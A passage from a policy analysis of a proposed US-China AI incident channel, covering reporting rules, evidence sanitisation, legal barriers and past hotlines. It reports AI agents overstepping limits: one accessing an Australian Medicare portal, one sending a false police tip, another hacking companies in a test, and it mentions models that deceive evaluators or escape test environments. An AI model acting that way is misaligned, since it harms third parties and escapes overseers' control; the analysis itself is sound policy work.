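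But the rules apply only to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that releasing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing such a service. The rules might also not require a Chinese company to report a gang that used its model only through a service for customers abroad.

China's 2025 incident reporting measures set much shorter deadlines than the American rules, but they also rely mainly on victims to report. An operator of critical infrastructure has at most one hour to report an incident above the lowest of four severity grades, and most other network operators have four hours. An AI company would have to report a serious attack on its own systems, but not an attack by a customer on someone else's systems.

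Li Qiang describes a system in which users flag problems, platforms check them, and companies and regulators deal with them together. Li's examples include Tencent's stricter entry requirements for apps and Weibo's removal of tutorials for AI products that break the rules. None of these examples involves a cyberattack on infrastructure or a biological plot, so they are weak evidence that companies would recognise and report such a case quickly.

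China's cybersecurity standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 as guidance. Zhao says that it lists dangers such as models that deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments, and that it recommends developers check safety during training. It does not give independent evaluators a legal right to monitor a model throughout training.

China's AI industry is also exploring two standards for sharing threat intelligence, one on technical requirements and one on a common format for describing threats. They were on the industry ministry's 2025 work plan, and Li still described them as exploratory in March 2026. Most of the attacks Li gives as examples target AI systems, such as poisoning training data or stealing a model. If the final standards keep that focus, they may be of limited use for describing a criminal who uses a working model to attack a hospital.

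Chinese officials may receive more reports than American officials but still struggle to combine them. Lee and Hedlin say that the internet regulator, the industry ministry and several other bodies share responsibility for AI, and that many technical experts work at research institutes that cannot demand a company's internal records. They suggest that the internet regulator define how companies should report and that technical bodies do the evaluations.

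### What delay costs: the Medicare portal case

A government can learn of an incident long after it happens, as a case in Australia shows. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI gained access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. No criminal was directing the agent. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access occurred.

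The message went to a general public inbox a month after OpenAI's discovery, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologised and said that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. A rule requiring notification within 72 hours of discovery would have saved about four weeks, but not the eight weeks that passed before the company knew.

Other companies have also been slow to notice or disclose such cases. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company did not detect it for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. Anthropic told the police within about a week of detecting it. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so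 only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta.

These cases involved agents in tests, and companies may find a criminal customer sooner because they look for malicious use. But if a criminal had entered the Medicare portal and the warning had taken as long, the criminal's rented servers might have passed to other customers and hosting companies might have deleted their logs. Eighty-four days is also 40% to 70% of the four to seven months that open-weight models might take to catch up.

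A company could reduce the delay by sending a short first message once it had reasonable evidence and correcting it later, as in the sample notice from Jiangsu. The TechRadar contributor, who co-founded a security company, recommends that organisations keep their own access logs long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered late. Those logs would also let a victim check an AI company's account of the incident.

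### Letting the companies share directly

One way around these gaps is to ask AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. An anonymous source described this American idea to The Jerusalem Post, but the two governments' September statements did not mention it.

The main advantage of direct sharing between companies is speed. If an American company banned an extortionist, a Chinese company could search for the same email address or payment details within minutes. A warning sent through both governments would have to pass through at least one agency in each country first. Direct sharing could also help when an attacker divides a job between an American model and a Chinese one.

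The companies could compare banned customers without exchanging readable lists. Each would convert its banned customers' email addresses into codes, with the same address always producing the same code, and the companies would look for matches. But a company could still calculate the codes for millions of known addresses and see which ones were on the other company's list.

American companies already share some information with one another. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities in advanced models. MITRE, the organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue, launched a wider scheme in October 2024, in which anyone can submit an AI incident and a group of trusted organisations receives anonymised data. Its collaborators included Microsoft,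 Intel and JPMorgan Chase, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Defenders can learn about an attack method from anonymised data, but the data may not help another company recognise the same attacker.

Antitrust law is a problem mainly if the sharing goes beyond security. Competitors that exchanged prices or release plans, or agreed on which customers to refuse, could face antitrust claims. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That statement applies more clearly to malware fingerprints than to a joint blacklist of people who have asked about biological viruses. The companies could lower the risk by sharing only what they need to stop an attack and deciding separately whether to close an account.

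Distrust is a bigger obstacle. The same anonymous source said that Washington also wanted to raise allegations that Chinese companies were distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. In June, Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of doing this with an Anthropic model. Anthropic probably would not want to tell Moonshot how it detects suspicious accounts, since that could help a company distill its models undetected. Bessent has a different reason to doubt self-policing. Yeni Şafak reports that he told Congress the government could not let large laboratories capture regulation.

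If companies shared information directly with each other, their governments could still obtain it. China's National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese company could not promise to withhold a warning from the Chinese government. American companies must obey court orders and secret surveillance directives, so a Chinese company would have to assume that its customers' details could reach US agencies. Each government might then receive information without having promised to protect it or to send anything in return. Laws on sending personal data abroad would also limit what the companies could exchange.

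Direct sharing between companies is more practical for narrow technical warnings than for suspects' names. An American company could tell a Chinese one that a malware program was using a stolen key to the Chinese company's model, and the Chinese company could cancel the key without learning anything about the American company's safeguards. If lives are in danger, the company giving the warning should alert its own government at the same time, because another AI company cannot seize a server, stop a parcel or arrest anyone.

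## Removing what the law or security forbids sharing

Before a government sends its evidence on a case to its rival, officials must sanitise the file, which means removing anything that would reveal sources, methods, personal data or dangerous knowledge. They must also remove anything the law forbids them to send.

Take the invented ransomware attack on the Ohio hospital, which the gang controlled from rented servers in Guangdong. Suppose the American file contains:

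- the hospital's logs, with the addresses of the servers;
- the gang's conversations with an American AI model, and the AI company's account of how it noticed them;
- details of a flaw in the hospital's remote-access software, which the maker has not yet repaired;
- an intercepted phone call in which a gang member discusses the ransom;
- the name of that member, a Chinese citizen living in Thailand whose parents live in Guangdong.

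The Chinese police could act on the server addresses immediately. The Chinese government could use much of the other information for purposes unrelated to the hospital.

### What American law restricts

The intercepted call is probably the hardest item to release. Under a 2009 executive order, American officials classify information as confidential, secret or top secret according to the damage its disclosure could do. If the agency that intercepted the call marks its report NOFORN ("no foreign nationals"), officials cannot share the report with any foreign government without that agency's permission. Neither government has announced who would settle a disagreement over a notice, for example if the FBI wanted to warn Beijing and the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to protect its source. In Washington, the White House would probably decide.

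Intelligence agencies often avoid the problem by writing a tearline, a short version of a report that gives the facts without the source. A tearline about the two servers would be safe, because their addresses could have come from the hospital's own logs. But if it mentioned the lowest ransom the gang had privately agreed to accept, any reader would realise that somebody had been eavesdropping on the gang.

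The United States can warn a rival about a threat even when the intelligence behind the warning is classified. A 2015 directive requires American intelligence agencies to warn of credible, specific threats to kill, seriously injure or kidnap people, with exceptions such as when a warning would endanger a source. The White House said it had warned Russia under this policy before the Crocus City Hall attack.

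The Stored Communications Act of 1986 may also restrict sharing the gang's conversations. It generally forbids companies that carry or store communications for the public to "knowingly divulge" their contents, and investigators normally need a judge's warrant to get them. In an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury", a company may volunteer the contents to a "governmental entity", which the act defines to include only American authorities. The AI company could therefore use the exception to tell the FBI but not the Chinese police. Congress wrote the act long before modern AI chatbots existed, and lawyers can argue about how far it covers conversations with them.

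The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 makes companies more willing to give the US government information. It protects them from liability when they share data on cyber threats and vulnerabilities with the government or each other, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) explains. A company must first remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The act doesn't protect companies that share with foreign governments. It also covers only cyber threats, so it would not help a company that wanted to report a suspicious conversation about a biological virus.

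The act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, and it has already lapsed twice, in the autumn of 2025 and in early 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the defence bill passed by the House of Representatives would renew it through 2035, but that the Senate's version has stalled. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. Business groups told Congress that another lapse would put the Treasury's Gold Eagle clearinghouse at risk. Companies could still report attacks without the act, but their lawyers would have more reason to advise against it, and the US government might then have less information to share with China.

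### What Chinese law restricts

Article 36 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires official approval before anyone provides data stored in China to "any overseas judicial or law enforcement body". The company in Guangdong that rents out the servers therefore could not lawfully give their contents to the FBI on its own authority. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, it can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its licence. In the hypothetical case of the Shanghai DNA order, the supplier could hold the parcel but would need approval to tell the FBI who had ordered it.

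A second law applies when a foreign state wants help with a criminal case. Under Article 4 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on International Mutual Legal Assistance* (2018), nobody in China "may provide to a foreign state evidentiary materials or assistance" without approval. The Ministry of Justice or another liaison authority first checks the request's paperwork, and then the body responsible for the subject, such as the Ministry of Public Security, decides whether to help. That body can refuse, postpone its help to protect a Chinese investigation, or set conditions that the foreign state must accept in writing.

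Both laws restrict companies more than they restrict the Chinese government, which can grant the necessary approval itself. They matter mainly because they prevent American investigators from going directly to a Chinese company when the official channel is slow.

The state secrets law restricts officials too. Article 13 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) classifies secrets about "the investigation of criminal offences" as state secrets if a leak could harm national security or interests. The 2024 revision kept the original, broad definition of a state secret (Ross, *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, 2024). The hypothetical Chinese file on the Jiangsu power company could easily fall within that definition.

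NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) shows the final Chinese text beside the 2010 version. The official handling a matter proposes whether to classify it, and the head of the agency or a designated colleague approves. If the answer is unclear, the national or provincial secrecy administration decides. The 2010 law named the authorities that had to approve giving a state secret to foreigners and required a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. The 2024 law requires only that agencies follow the relevant state rules, so it does not specify who would approve a notice containing a secret.

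The 2024 law also covers data that become secret when combined. A list of every Chinese utility with the same controllers could be a state secret, even if a warning about one power company is harmless. Information that is not a state secret may still be a "work secret", a category that Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* describes as not clearly defined. An official who is unsure will probably withhold the information, because the law punishes leaks and the incident channel creates no known duty to warn.

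### Why evidence for a court takes longer than a warning

The two governments already have a formal procedure for exchanging criminal evidence under a mutual legal assistance agreement, which they signed in Beijing in June 2000 and which took effect in March 2001. Barry McCaffrey, then the White House drug policy director, called it "the first legal agreement between these two great countries", according to the *Transcript* of his press conference.

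Suppose an American prosecutor wants the contents of the Guangdong servers for a trial. Under the agreement, as published in the U.S. Department of State's *Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2000), the request would go through these steps:

1. The Justice Department sends a signed or sealed request, with a Chinese translation, to the Ministry of Justice in Beijing. It sets out the facts, the offences, the possible punishments and the evidence wanted.
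2. The ministry arranges for the appropriate Chinese authority to carry out the search under Chinese law.
3. The results come back through the two justice ministries, with whatever certification the American court needs, as far as Chinese law allows.

Either side may refuse a request if the conduct is not a crime in its own territory, if helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests, or if the request is politically motivated. Before refusing, it must discuss whether conditions would solve the problem, and it must explain any refusal. The recipient may not use the evidence for another case without the sender's consent. However, an American prosecutor may have a constitutional duty to disclose evidence to the defendant, and the agreement allows this if China receives notice first, so Chinese officials cannot be certain that what they send will stay private.

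A warning only needs to be reliable enough to act on, and the sender can correct it later. But a court may also need to know whether the police collected the evidence lawfully and whether anyone altered it. If Chinese prosecutors wanted a gang's AI conversations, the Justice Department would normally have to get a warrant from an American judge. The two countries' legal assistance agreement accepts urgent requests that aren't in writing if they are confirmed in writing within 15 days. This speeds up the request but not the judge's decision or the search.

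The procedure has also worked poorly, at least for bank records. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld contempt orders against three Chinese banks that had refused to comply with American subpoenas in a North Korean sanctions case. The banks argued that the United States should have used the 2000 agreement, but the Justice Department answered that earlier requests for bank records had produced little.

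The agreement leaves other channels open, so the two governments can send a warning and still make a formal request. The United States could ask China to preserve the Guangdong servers today and request their contents for a trial later. It could also have records preserved at China's request, because American investigators can order a company to keep records for 90 days, and renew the order once, without going to a judge.

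### Software flaws that have no patch

An unrepaired flaw in the hospital's software could let Chinese state hackers into every other organisation that uses the software. China's rules on software flaws add to American concerns about sharing such a flaw with China. Makers of network products must report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. The rule has been in force since September 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*. The police ministry issued it jointly with the industry ministry and the internet regulator (Duan and Xie, 2021).

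The rule's stated purpose is defensive. *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021) requires makers to ensure that flaws are repaired promptly and to help users take precautions. But researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argue that the reports also help state hackers. According to B2B Cyber Security, they suspect that the steady supply of previously unknown flaws used in Chinese attacks comes from the ministry's database. The rule gives the Chinese state early access to flaws, but that alone does not prove that its hackers used any particular one.

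China has similar reasons to distrust the United States. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017, American agencies weigh a flaw's value for intelligence and police work against the danger of leaving it open. They either tell the maker or keep the flaw secret and review the decision later. The NSA kept a Windows flaw secret and used it to develop a tool called EternalBlue, which an unknown group leaked in 2017. The WannaCry ransomware then used the tool to attack computers around the world, including in China. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

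The safest remedy is for the sender to tell the software's maker about the flaw and give the other government the details only when a patch is available. The 2021 Chinese rule allows telling the maker, even a foreign one, but otherwise bars giving information about flaws to "overseas organizations or individuals", according to Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021). A Chinese engineer who found a flaw in the controllers at the Chengdu water plant could therefore tell the American company that made them, but not an American utility that used them.

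Patching first may take the maker weeks, during which the gang can attack other hospitals, and a water plant may not be able to install the patch until its next shutdown. A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and systems like exploit_agent monitor for new patches. The details should therefore reach the other government as soon as the patch is out. Until then, the notice can recommend a precaution, such as restricting remote access to known addresses, without naming the product. This would protect hospitals that use the flawed software, but those that use different software would be inconvenienced without being any safer from this flaw.

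### Prompts and detection methods

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of copying American models through distillation. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports the agencies' claim that the companies had used millions of exchanges with models such as Claude and GPT since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this. China rejected the accusation as "groundless", The Straits Times reports.

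The NSA and other agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, according to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*. They object to companies using it at scale to extract restricted capabilities while spreading the work across many providers to avoid detection.

The few prompts in a notice would be little help in copying a model, since the alleged distillation campaigns needed millions of exchanges. A prompt that got around a model's safeguards is more dangerous because someone else could reuse it. An explanation of how the AI company noticed the gang may be even more sensitive, because the September advisory tells American companies to detect distillation by similar signs, such as unusual prompts, accounts and patterns of use.

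The information might also have to go to a company that the FBI has accused. If the Ohio gang had used a Moonshot model for part of the attack, the Chinese authorities would need to tell Moonshot what to search for in its records. Chinese companies also have secrets to protect. A prompt that defeated a Chinese model's safeguards would help American hackers too, and might embarrass the model's developer.

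The sender can describe the behaviour and leave out the prompt. It could say, for example, that the user claimed to be testing the hospital's security, told an agent to map the network and then asked for a program to encrypt the files. Moonshot could look for similar activity, but it could not search for the exact wording or test whether the prompt worked on its own model. The sender could release the prompt once the American company had fixed the weakness. Such a fix is less reassuring than a software patch, since a slightly different prompt might still work.

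The sender should also leave out how the company detected the user. This would make it harder for Chinese officials to judge whether the company had made a mistake, so the notice should at least include how confident the human reviewer is in the finding.

### Names and relatives

The gang member's name could help the Chinese police find other servers the member had rented. It could also lead them to the member's parents, who have done nothing wrong. American officials have good reason to worry about this. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over a campaign to make a former Chinese official living in New Jersey return to China. The plotters had brought his elderly father from China to put pressure on him. Beijing says its pursuit of fugitives abroad is lawful.

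Chinese officials might also hesitate to send names because American intelligence, if it learned that a Chinese engineer had committed a crime, could use that knowledge to recruit the engineer. Another reason is that Article 38 of the Data Security Law requires state bodies to keep the personal information they obtain in their work confidential.

Before sending a name, even in an informal notice, the two governments could apply a legal test from the 2000 agreement. The alleged conduct would have to be a crime in both countries, and there could be no substantial grounds for believing the case was about the person's politics, religion or ethnicity. A case against someone for locking a hospital's computers would normally pass. A case against the hypothetical exile who published files from a Xinjiang police database would probably fail because there would be substantial grounds for believing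 it was about politics or ethnicity. The test avoids the dispute over who is a terrorist, but the sender would still have to judge the recipient's motives.

A sender could also set conditions, such as requiring the recipient to use the name only for the hospital case. China's 2018 law allows its Foreign Ministry to give assurances when China asks another country for help, and requires the relevant Chinese authorities to keep them. But that procedure applies to formal requests, and Washington might never find out if police visited the parents anyway.

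Other details can identify a person even after the name is deleted. For example, few people are likely to be Chinese citizens in Chiang Mai who used to work for a particular Shenzhen hosting company. Officials should also check whether the suspect's employer, home town, contacts or payment cards would identify them, and remove relatives' details unless the relatives are also suspects. They could call the suspect "Person A" so that both governments could discuss the case. If the Chinese police found a name on the servers and asked whether it was Person A's, confirming it would reveal as much as sending the name, so officials should apply the same test before doing so.

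Withholding the name gives the suspect time to disappear. In the Ohio case, that risk is reasonable at first, because the police can secure the servers without knowing who rented them. But if the gang were about to attack another hospital and only the suspect could stop it, people could die while the police waited for full legal review.

### What remains of the Ohio file

After sanitisation, the American notice might look like this:

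| Original file | What China receives | What China cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Server addresses and connection times | All of it | Nothing lost |
| Harm to the hospital | "Hospital computers locked; ambulances turned away" | Contact the hospital directly |
| Software flaw | Advice to restrict remote access; details after a patch | Check for the flaw immediately |
| AI conversations | A summary of what the agent did | Search for the exact prompts |
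| AI company's detection method | Only the reviewer's confidence in the finding | Check or copy the method |
| Intercepted call | Nothing | Judge the evidence against the suspect |
| Suspect's name | "Person A", until the case passes the legal test | Search for the suspect's other servers |
| Parents' details | Nothing | Question or pressure them |
| Request | Preserve both servers and look for the unlocking keys | Nothing lost |

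The Chinese police could still find the keys to unlock the hospital's computers, although they would know little about the gang. The notice about the Shanghai DNA order would lose even less of its value, since the supplier already has the customer's name and the sequence. But if a notice were mainly meant to identify someone, as with the students in Changsha whom Anthropic linked to espionage, there might be almost nothing useful left to send.

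## Sending a notice and getting an answer

Once officials have cleared a notice, it has to reach someone on the other side who can act on it. In the invented Ohio case, the ransomware gang could wipe its servers in Guangdong within hours, so a notice left unread over a weekend would be almost useless. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what either side should do after an alert.

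### The offices at each end

The choice of negotiators gives little indication of who will run the channel. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, presented the American proposal in September to Vice Premier He Lifeng and China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). All four mainly handle economic policy and would not normally deal with a cyberattack on a hospital.

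Several other agencies could handle notices for the United States. The FBI can investigate, and CISA can warn the operators of similar equipment. The State Department runs a centre that has exchanged arms control notices with Moscow since 1988. In China, the Ministry of Public Security can order companies to preserve evidence, the national computer emergency team (CNCERT) handles technical warnings, and the Foreign Ministry led the 2024 talks on AI. A biological case would also need the health authorities. Triolo suggested to VOA that technical staff could work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Such staff would understand the models but would have no authority to seize servers.

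The simplest arrangement would be one office in each country that receives every notice and passes it to the right specialists. In *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (China Daily, 2026), Sun Chenghao of CISS said that the two sides could identify responsible departments, and that several departments might have to coordinate. The State Department's centre would be a reasonable American choice because it has long exchanged notices with a rival and is neither a police force nor an intelligence agency. China's choice is harder. The Ministry of Public Security could act fastest, but it is also the police force that might use a suspect's name to pressure relatives. The Foreign Ministry would worry American officials less, but it would have to ask the police to do almost everything.

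Each office would need staff at all hours, because Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington. The duty officer would also need authority to reply, because an answer due in half an hour could take a day if the officer had to ask a minister first. The governments could agree in advance that duty officers may acknowledge a notice, ask questions about it, warn operators and have a company preserve its records. Naming a suspect or accusing a state would still require senior approval.

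Translation can cause mistakes as well as delay. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an American reader might not know whether a Chinese notice reported a malfunction in a model or an attack on it. An agreed glossary and a standard form would prevent some mistakes. Each side could write in its own language, as Washington and Moscow do on their hotline, and attach a rough translation so the recipient can start work at once.

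### Warnings, requests and routine exchanges

Different messages need different people to answer them. The deadlines in this table are only suggestions:

| Message | Example | Who handles it | Answer due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent warning | An intruder can change the chemical dose at a water plant | Duty officers, who alert similar plants | Acknowledgement within 30 minutes |
| Request for help | Please preserve two rented servers | Police, lawyers and company contacts | Acknowledgement within 30 minutes, first answer within 12 hours |
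| Routine exchange of trends | Ransomware gangs are stealing more AI access keys | Technical analysts | At the next monthly meeting |

An acknowledgement should mean only that a person has received the notice and understood it. If it also implied that the recipient accepted the sender's account, a cautious official would delay sending it. If no acknowledgement arrives in time, the sender should try a second office and then the embassy.

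A request for help is of little use without a reply, but an urgent warning is useful even if the other side never answers, because the recipient can protect its own utilities without telling anyone. Neither should wait for the monthly meeting. Analysts who discuss trends do not need the names or server addresses from an active case.

The channel might also carry assurances. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* suggests that one government could tell the other when an autonomous system has done something that looks like an attack. A duty officer can forward such a message, but the recipient will want to hear it from someone senior. Sisson told VOA that the two leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

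Godek and Elmgren would combine these tasks in one standing dialogue. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials and representatives from industry and cybersecurity. These groups would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for notices, and review what happened after each incident. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* likewise recommends starting with a working group that shares information that both sides can easily share before moving on to deeper cooperation.

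### The cybercrime agreement of 2015

The two governments have tried something similar before. In September 2015 President Barack Obama and Xi agreed that each country would respond promptly when the other asked for information or help with malicious cyber activity. They also promised that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Ministers would meet twice a year to review the speed and quality of each side's responses, and the two sides would use a hotline to resolve problems with particular requests. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security led the American side, and the minister of public security led the Chinese side.

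The ministers met three times, in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016. Officials from both countries held a joint tabletop exercise in April 2016, and the hotline was working by the end of that year. The published summaries list fraud, child exploitation and terrorists' use of technology as areas for cooperation. They do not appear to show how many requests were made or how long either side took to answer. The Washington Post reported in October 2015 that China had arrested several hackers whom American officials had identified, but China made those arrests shortly before the agreement, when it was trying to avoid sanctions.

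In 2017 the first Trump administration replaced this arrangement with a broader dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity. At a meeting that October, both sides promised to keep using the hotline, but the dialogue does not seem to have met again. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with hacking on behalf of the Ministry of State Security. American officials accused Beijing of breaking its promise about trade secrets, which Beijing denied. Neither government appears to have announced that the hotline had ended, so it is hard to say when it stopped working or whether anybody used it in an emergency.

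The agreement dealt with criminals and state hackers together, and the dispute over state hackers may have ended the cooperation against criminals. But a trade war and a change of president came at about the same time, so the cause is uncertain. The case does show that a regular timetable can lapse under a new administration. The official dialogue on AI stopped in the same way after Geneva, and Xiao calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without one.

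### Drug cases and the suspension of August 2022

Cooperation against drugs has produced more visible results. In 2017 American investigators gave the Chinese police a lead about an online seller of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. The police traced the people behind the sales, and in November 2019 a court in Xingtai, in northern China, convicted nine of them. A notice about a ransomware gang might lead to a similar result. However, the fentanyl case took more than two years, so it is poor evidence that the two police forces could act together overnight.

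On 5 August 2022 Beijing suspended the cooperation on drugs because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The drug investigators' work had nothing to do with Taiwan. Beijing also suspended legal assistance in criminal cases, work against transnational crime, the return of illegal migrants and climate talks, and it cancelled three sets of military meetings.

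In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to resume cooperation on drug control, and a joint working group met in Beijing the following January. In return, the United States removed a Chinese police forensic institute from a trade blacklist. It had listed the institute in 2020 over abuses in Xinjiang, and Beijing had called the listing an obstacle to cooperation.

The cooperation continues. After the September 2026 summit, the United States welcomed Chinese export controls on two more chemicals used to make fentanyl, according to Global News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump credited cooperation with China for a 97% fall in fentanyl arriving by sea. That figure is weak evidence that cooperation has reduced the supply, because traffickers bring most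 of the drug into the United States overland from Mexico.

### The unanswered defence call

In 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to set up a telephone link. On 4 February 2023, immediately after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The Chinese ministry refused. It said afterwards that the United States, by using force, had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation.

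The ministry had received the request and chose not to talk, so a better telephone would not have helped. Other calls seem to have reached nobody. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that on the few occasions when Americans had used a hotline to China, it had rung for hours in an empty room. One common explanation is that Chinese officials will not speak to foreigners in a crisis until their leaders have decided what to say. Outsiders cannot easily check this, but if it is true, a duty officer's authority to reply matters far more than the equipment.

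The two militaries resumed senior contacts after the same November 2023 summit that restored the work on drugs. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, Global News reports. That memorandum is separate from the AI channel. The maritime safety consultations that Godek and Elmgren take as their model have lasted since 1998, but Beijing cancelled their meetings, among others, in August 2022.

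### The American and Russian centres

Washington and Moscow have much more experience exchanging notices. They set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. The Soviet embassy could only hope that its messenger would go straight to the telegraph office, according to *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, a Lawfare article (Ruhl, 2024). Leaders used the hotline during the Six-Day War in 1967 and in later crises.

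The nuclear risk reduction centres handle more routine messages. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create them in 1987 and opened them the following year, one in the State Department and the other in Moscow. Staff are on duty day and night to exchange notices in agreed formats about events such as missile launches and movements of weapons. Between 2011 and early 2023, the centres exchanged more than 25,000 notices under one treaty alone, the New START treaty on nuclear weapons.

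In June 2013 Obama and President Vladimir Putin added cyber incidents to the centres' work. They also arranged for the two countries' computer emergency teams to exchange technical information, and set up a direct telephone line between senior security officials at the White House and the Kremlin. Technicians, duty officers and senior officials each had their own channel, which is a sensible model for AI incidents.

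The best-known use of the cyber link came on 31 October 2016, when the Obama administration sent a warning about Russian interference in the presidential election. The Washington Post later reported that Moscow confirmed receipt the next day but sent its answer, a denial, only after the election on 8 November. The warning accused the Russian government itself, so a request for help against a criminal gang might have received a more useful reply.

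Russia stopped sending New START notices in 2023, after suspending its participation in the treaty, but said it would keep announcing ballistic missile launches under an older agreement. So the centres continued part of their work despite the war in Ukraine and the worst relations in decades. Regular exchanges probably helped, since both sides had trained staff and familiar procedures. But many of the notices were required by treaty, whereas neither country is obliged to send notices through the AI channel.

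### Building a habit before a crisis

In *Before the first AI crisis*, a post for the US-based Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an AI crisis. Regular use of a communication channel would reveal a wrong telephone number, a mistranslated term or an officer without authority while such mistakes were still harmless. Operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline exchange test messages every hour. The United States and China could start with a weekly test at an unannounced time and a joint exercise twice a year, with AI companies and utilities taking part.

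Former American officials support regular contact for different reasons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, has written that nothing can replace direct engagement between the governments, "even if it is quite modest at first". David Edelman, who has taken part in the Track II talks on AI for years, says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that both countries worry about entering a conflict unintentionally. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, says talking also helps Washington learn about China's successes and failures in AI, including vulnerabilities the United States might exploit. Her argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it would give Chinese officials a good reason to say as little as possible.

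Zhou Bo, also of CISS, told China Daily that a mechanism for AI crises should have clear conditions for when one side contacts the other. Clear conditions would help most in the first hours, when an official who is unsure whether a case is serious enough to report will be tempted to wait. But regular contact cannot create the political will to answer. Chinese drug police were already used to working with Americans in 2022, but Beijing stopped them within days of Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

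### Whether Beijing would keep the line open

American sceptics argue that Beijing treats hotlines as political favours, granting them when relations are good and withdrawing them to punish Washington. They can point to August 2022 and February 2023, and to July 2024, when China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. On this view, a channel would fail when the two countries most needed it, and American officials who relied on it would lose time.

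Chinese officials, by contrast, say the United States cannot expect help on issues it cares about while acting against China's core interests, which Beijing believes it does over Taiwan. When the American climate envoy John Kerry asked in 2021 to keep climate cooperation separate from other disputes, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told him that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later turn to desert too. Some Chinese military thinkers also fear that a reliable hotline would encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast.

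Beijing has broken off contacts, as the sceptics say, but so has Washington, which postponed Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing over the balloon. Not every dispute stops cooperation. China made its Shenzhen pledge on AI and drugs only days after Washington moved to tighten limits on China's access to AI technology, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. But the leaders were getting on well at the time, so the pledge is weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis over Taiwan.

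Others in Washington worry more about where the talks could lead than whether they might stop. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports channels for managing crises but warns against letting the discussions drift towards enforceable limits on American companies. Such critics should find it easier to accept a channel that carries only notices about particular attacks.

Beijing would also have more reason to keep the channel open if it regularly received useful warnings about threats to Chinese hospitals and power companies. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well each side protects sensitive information. American officials should still plan for Beijing not to answer, and should never delay protecting a utility while they wait for a reply.

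### The first 48 hours after an attack on a utility

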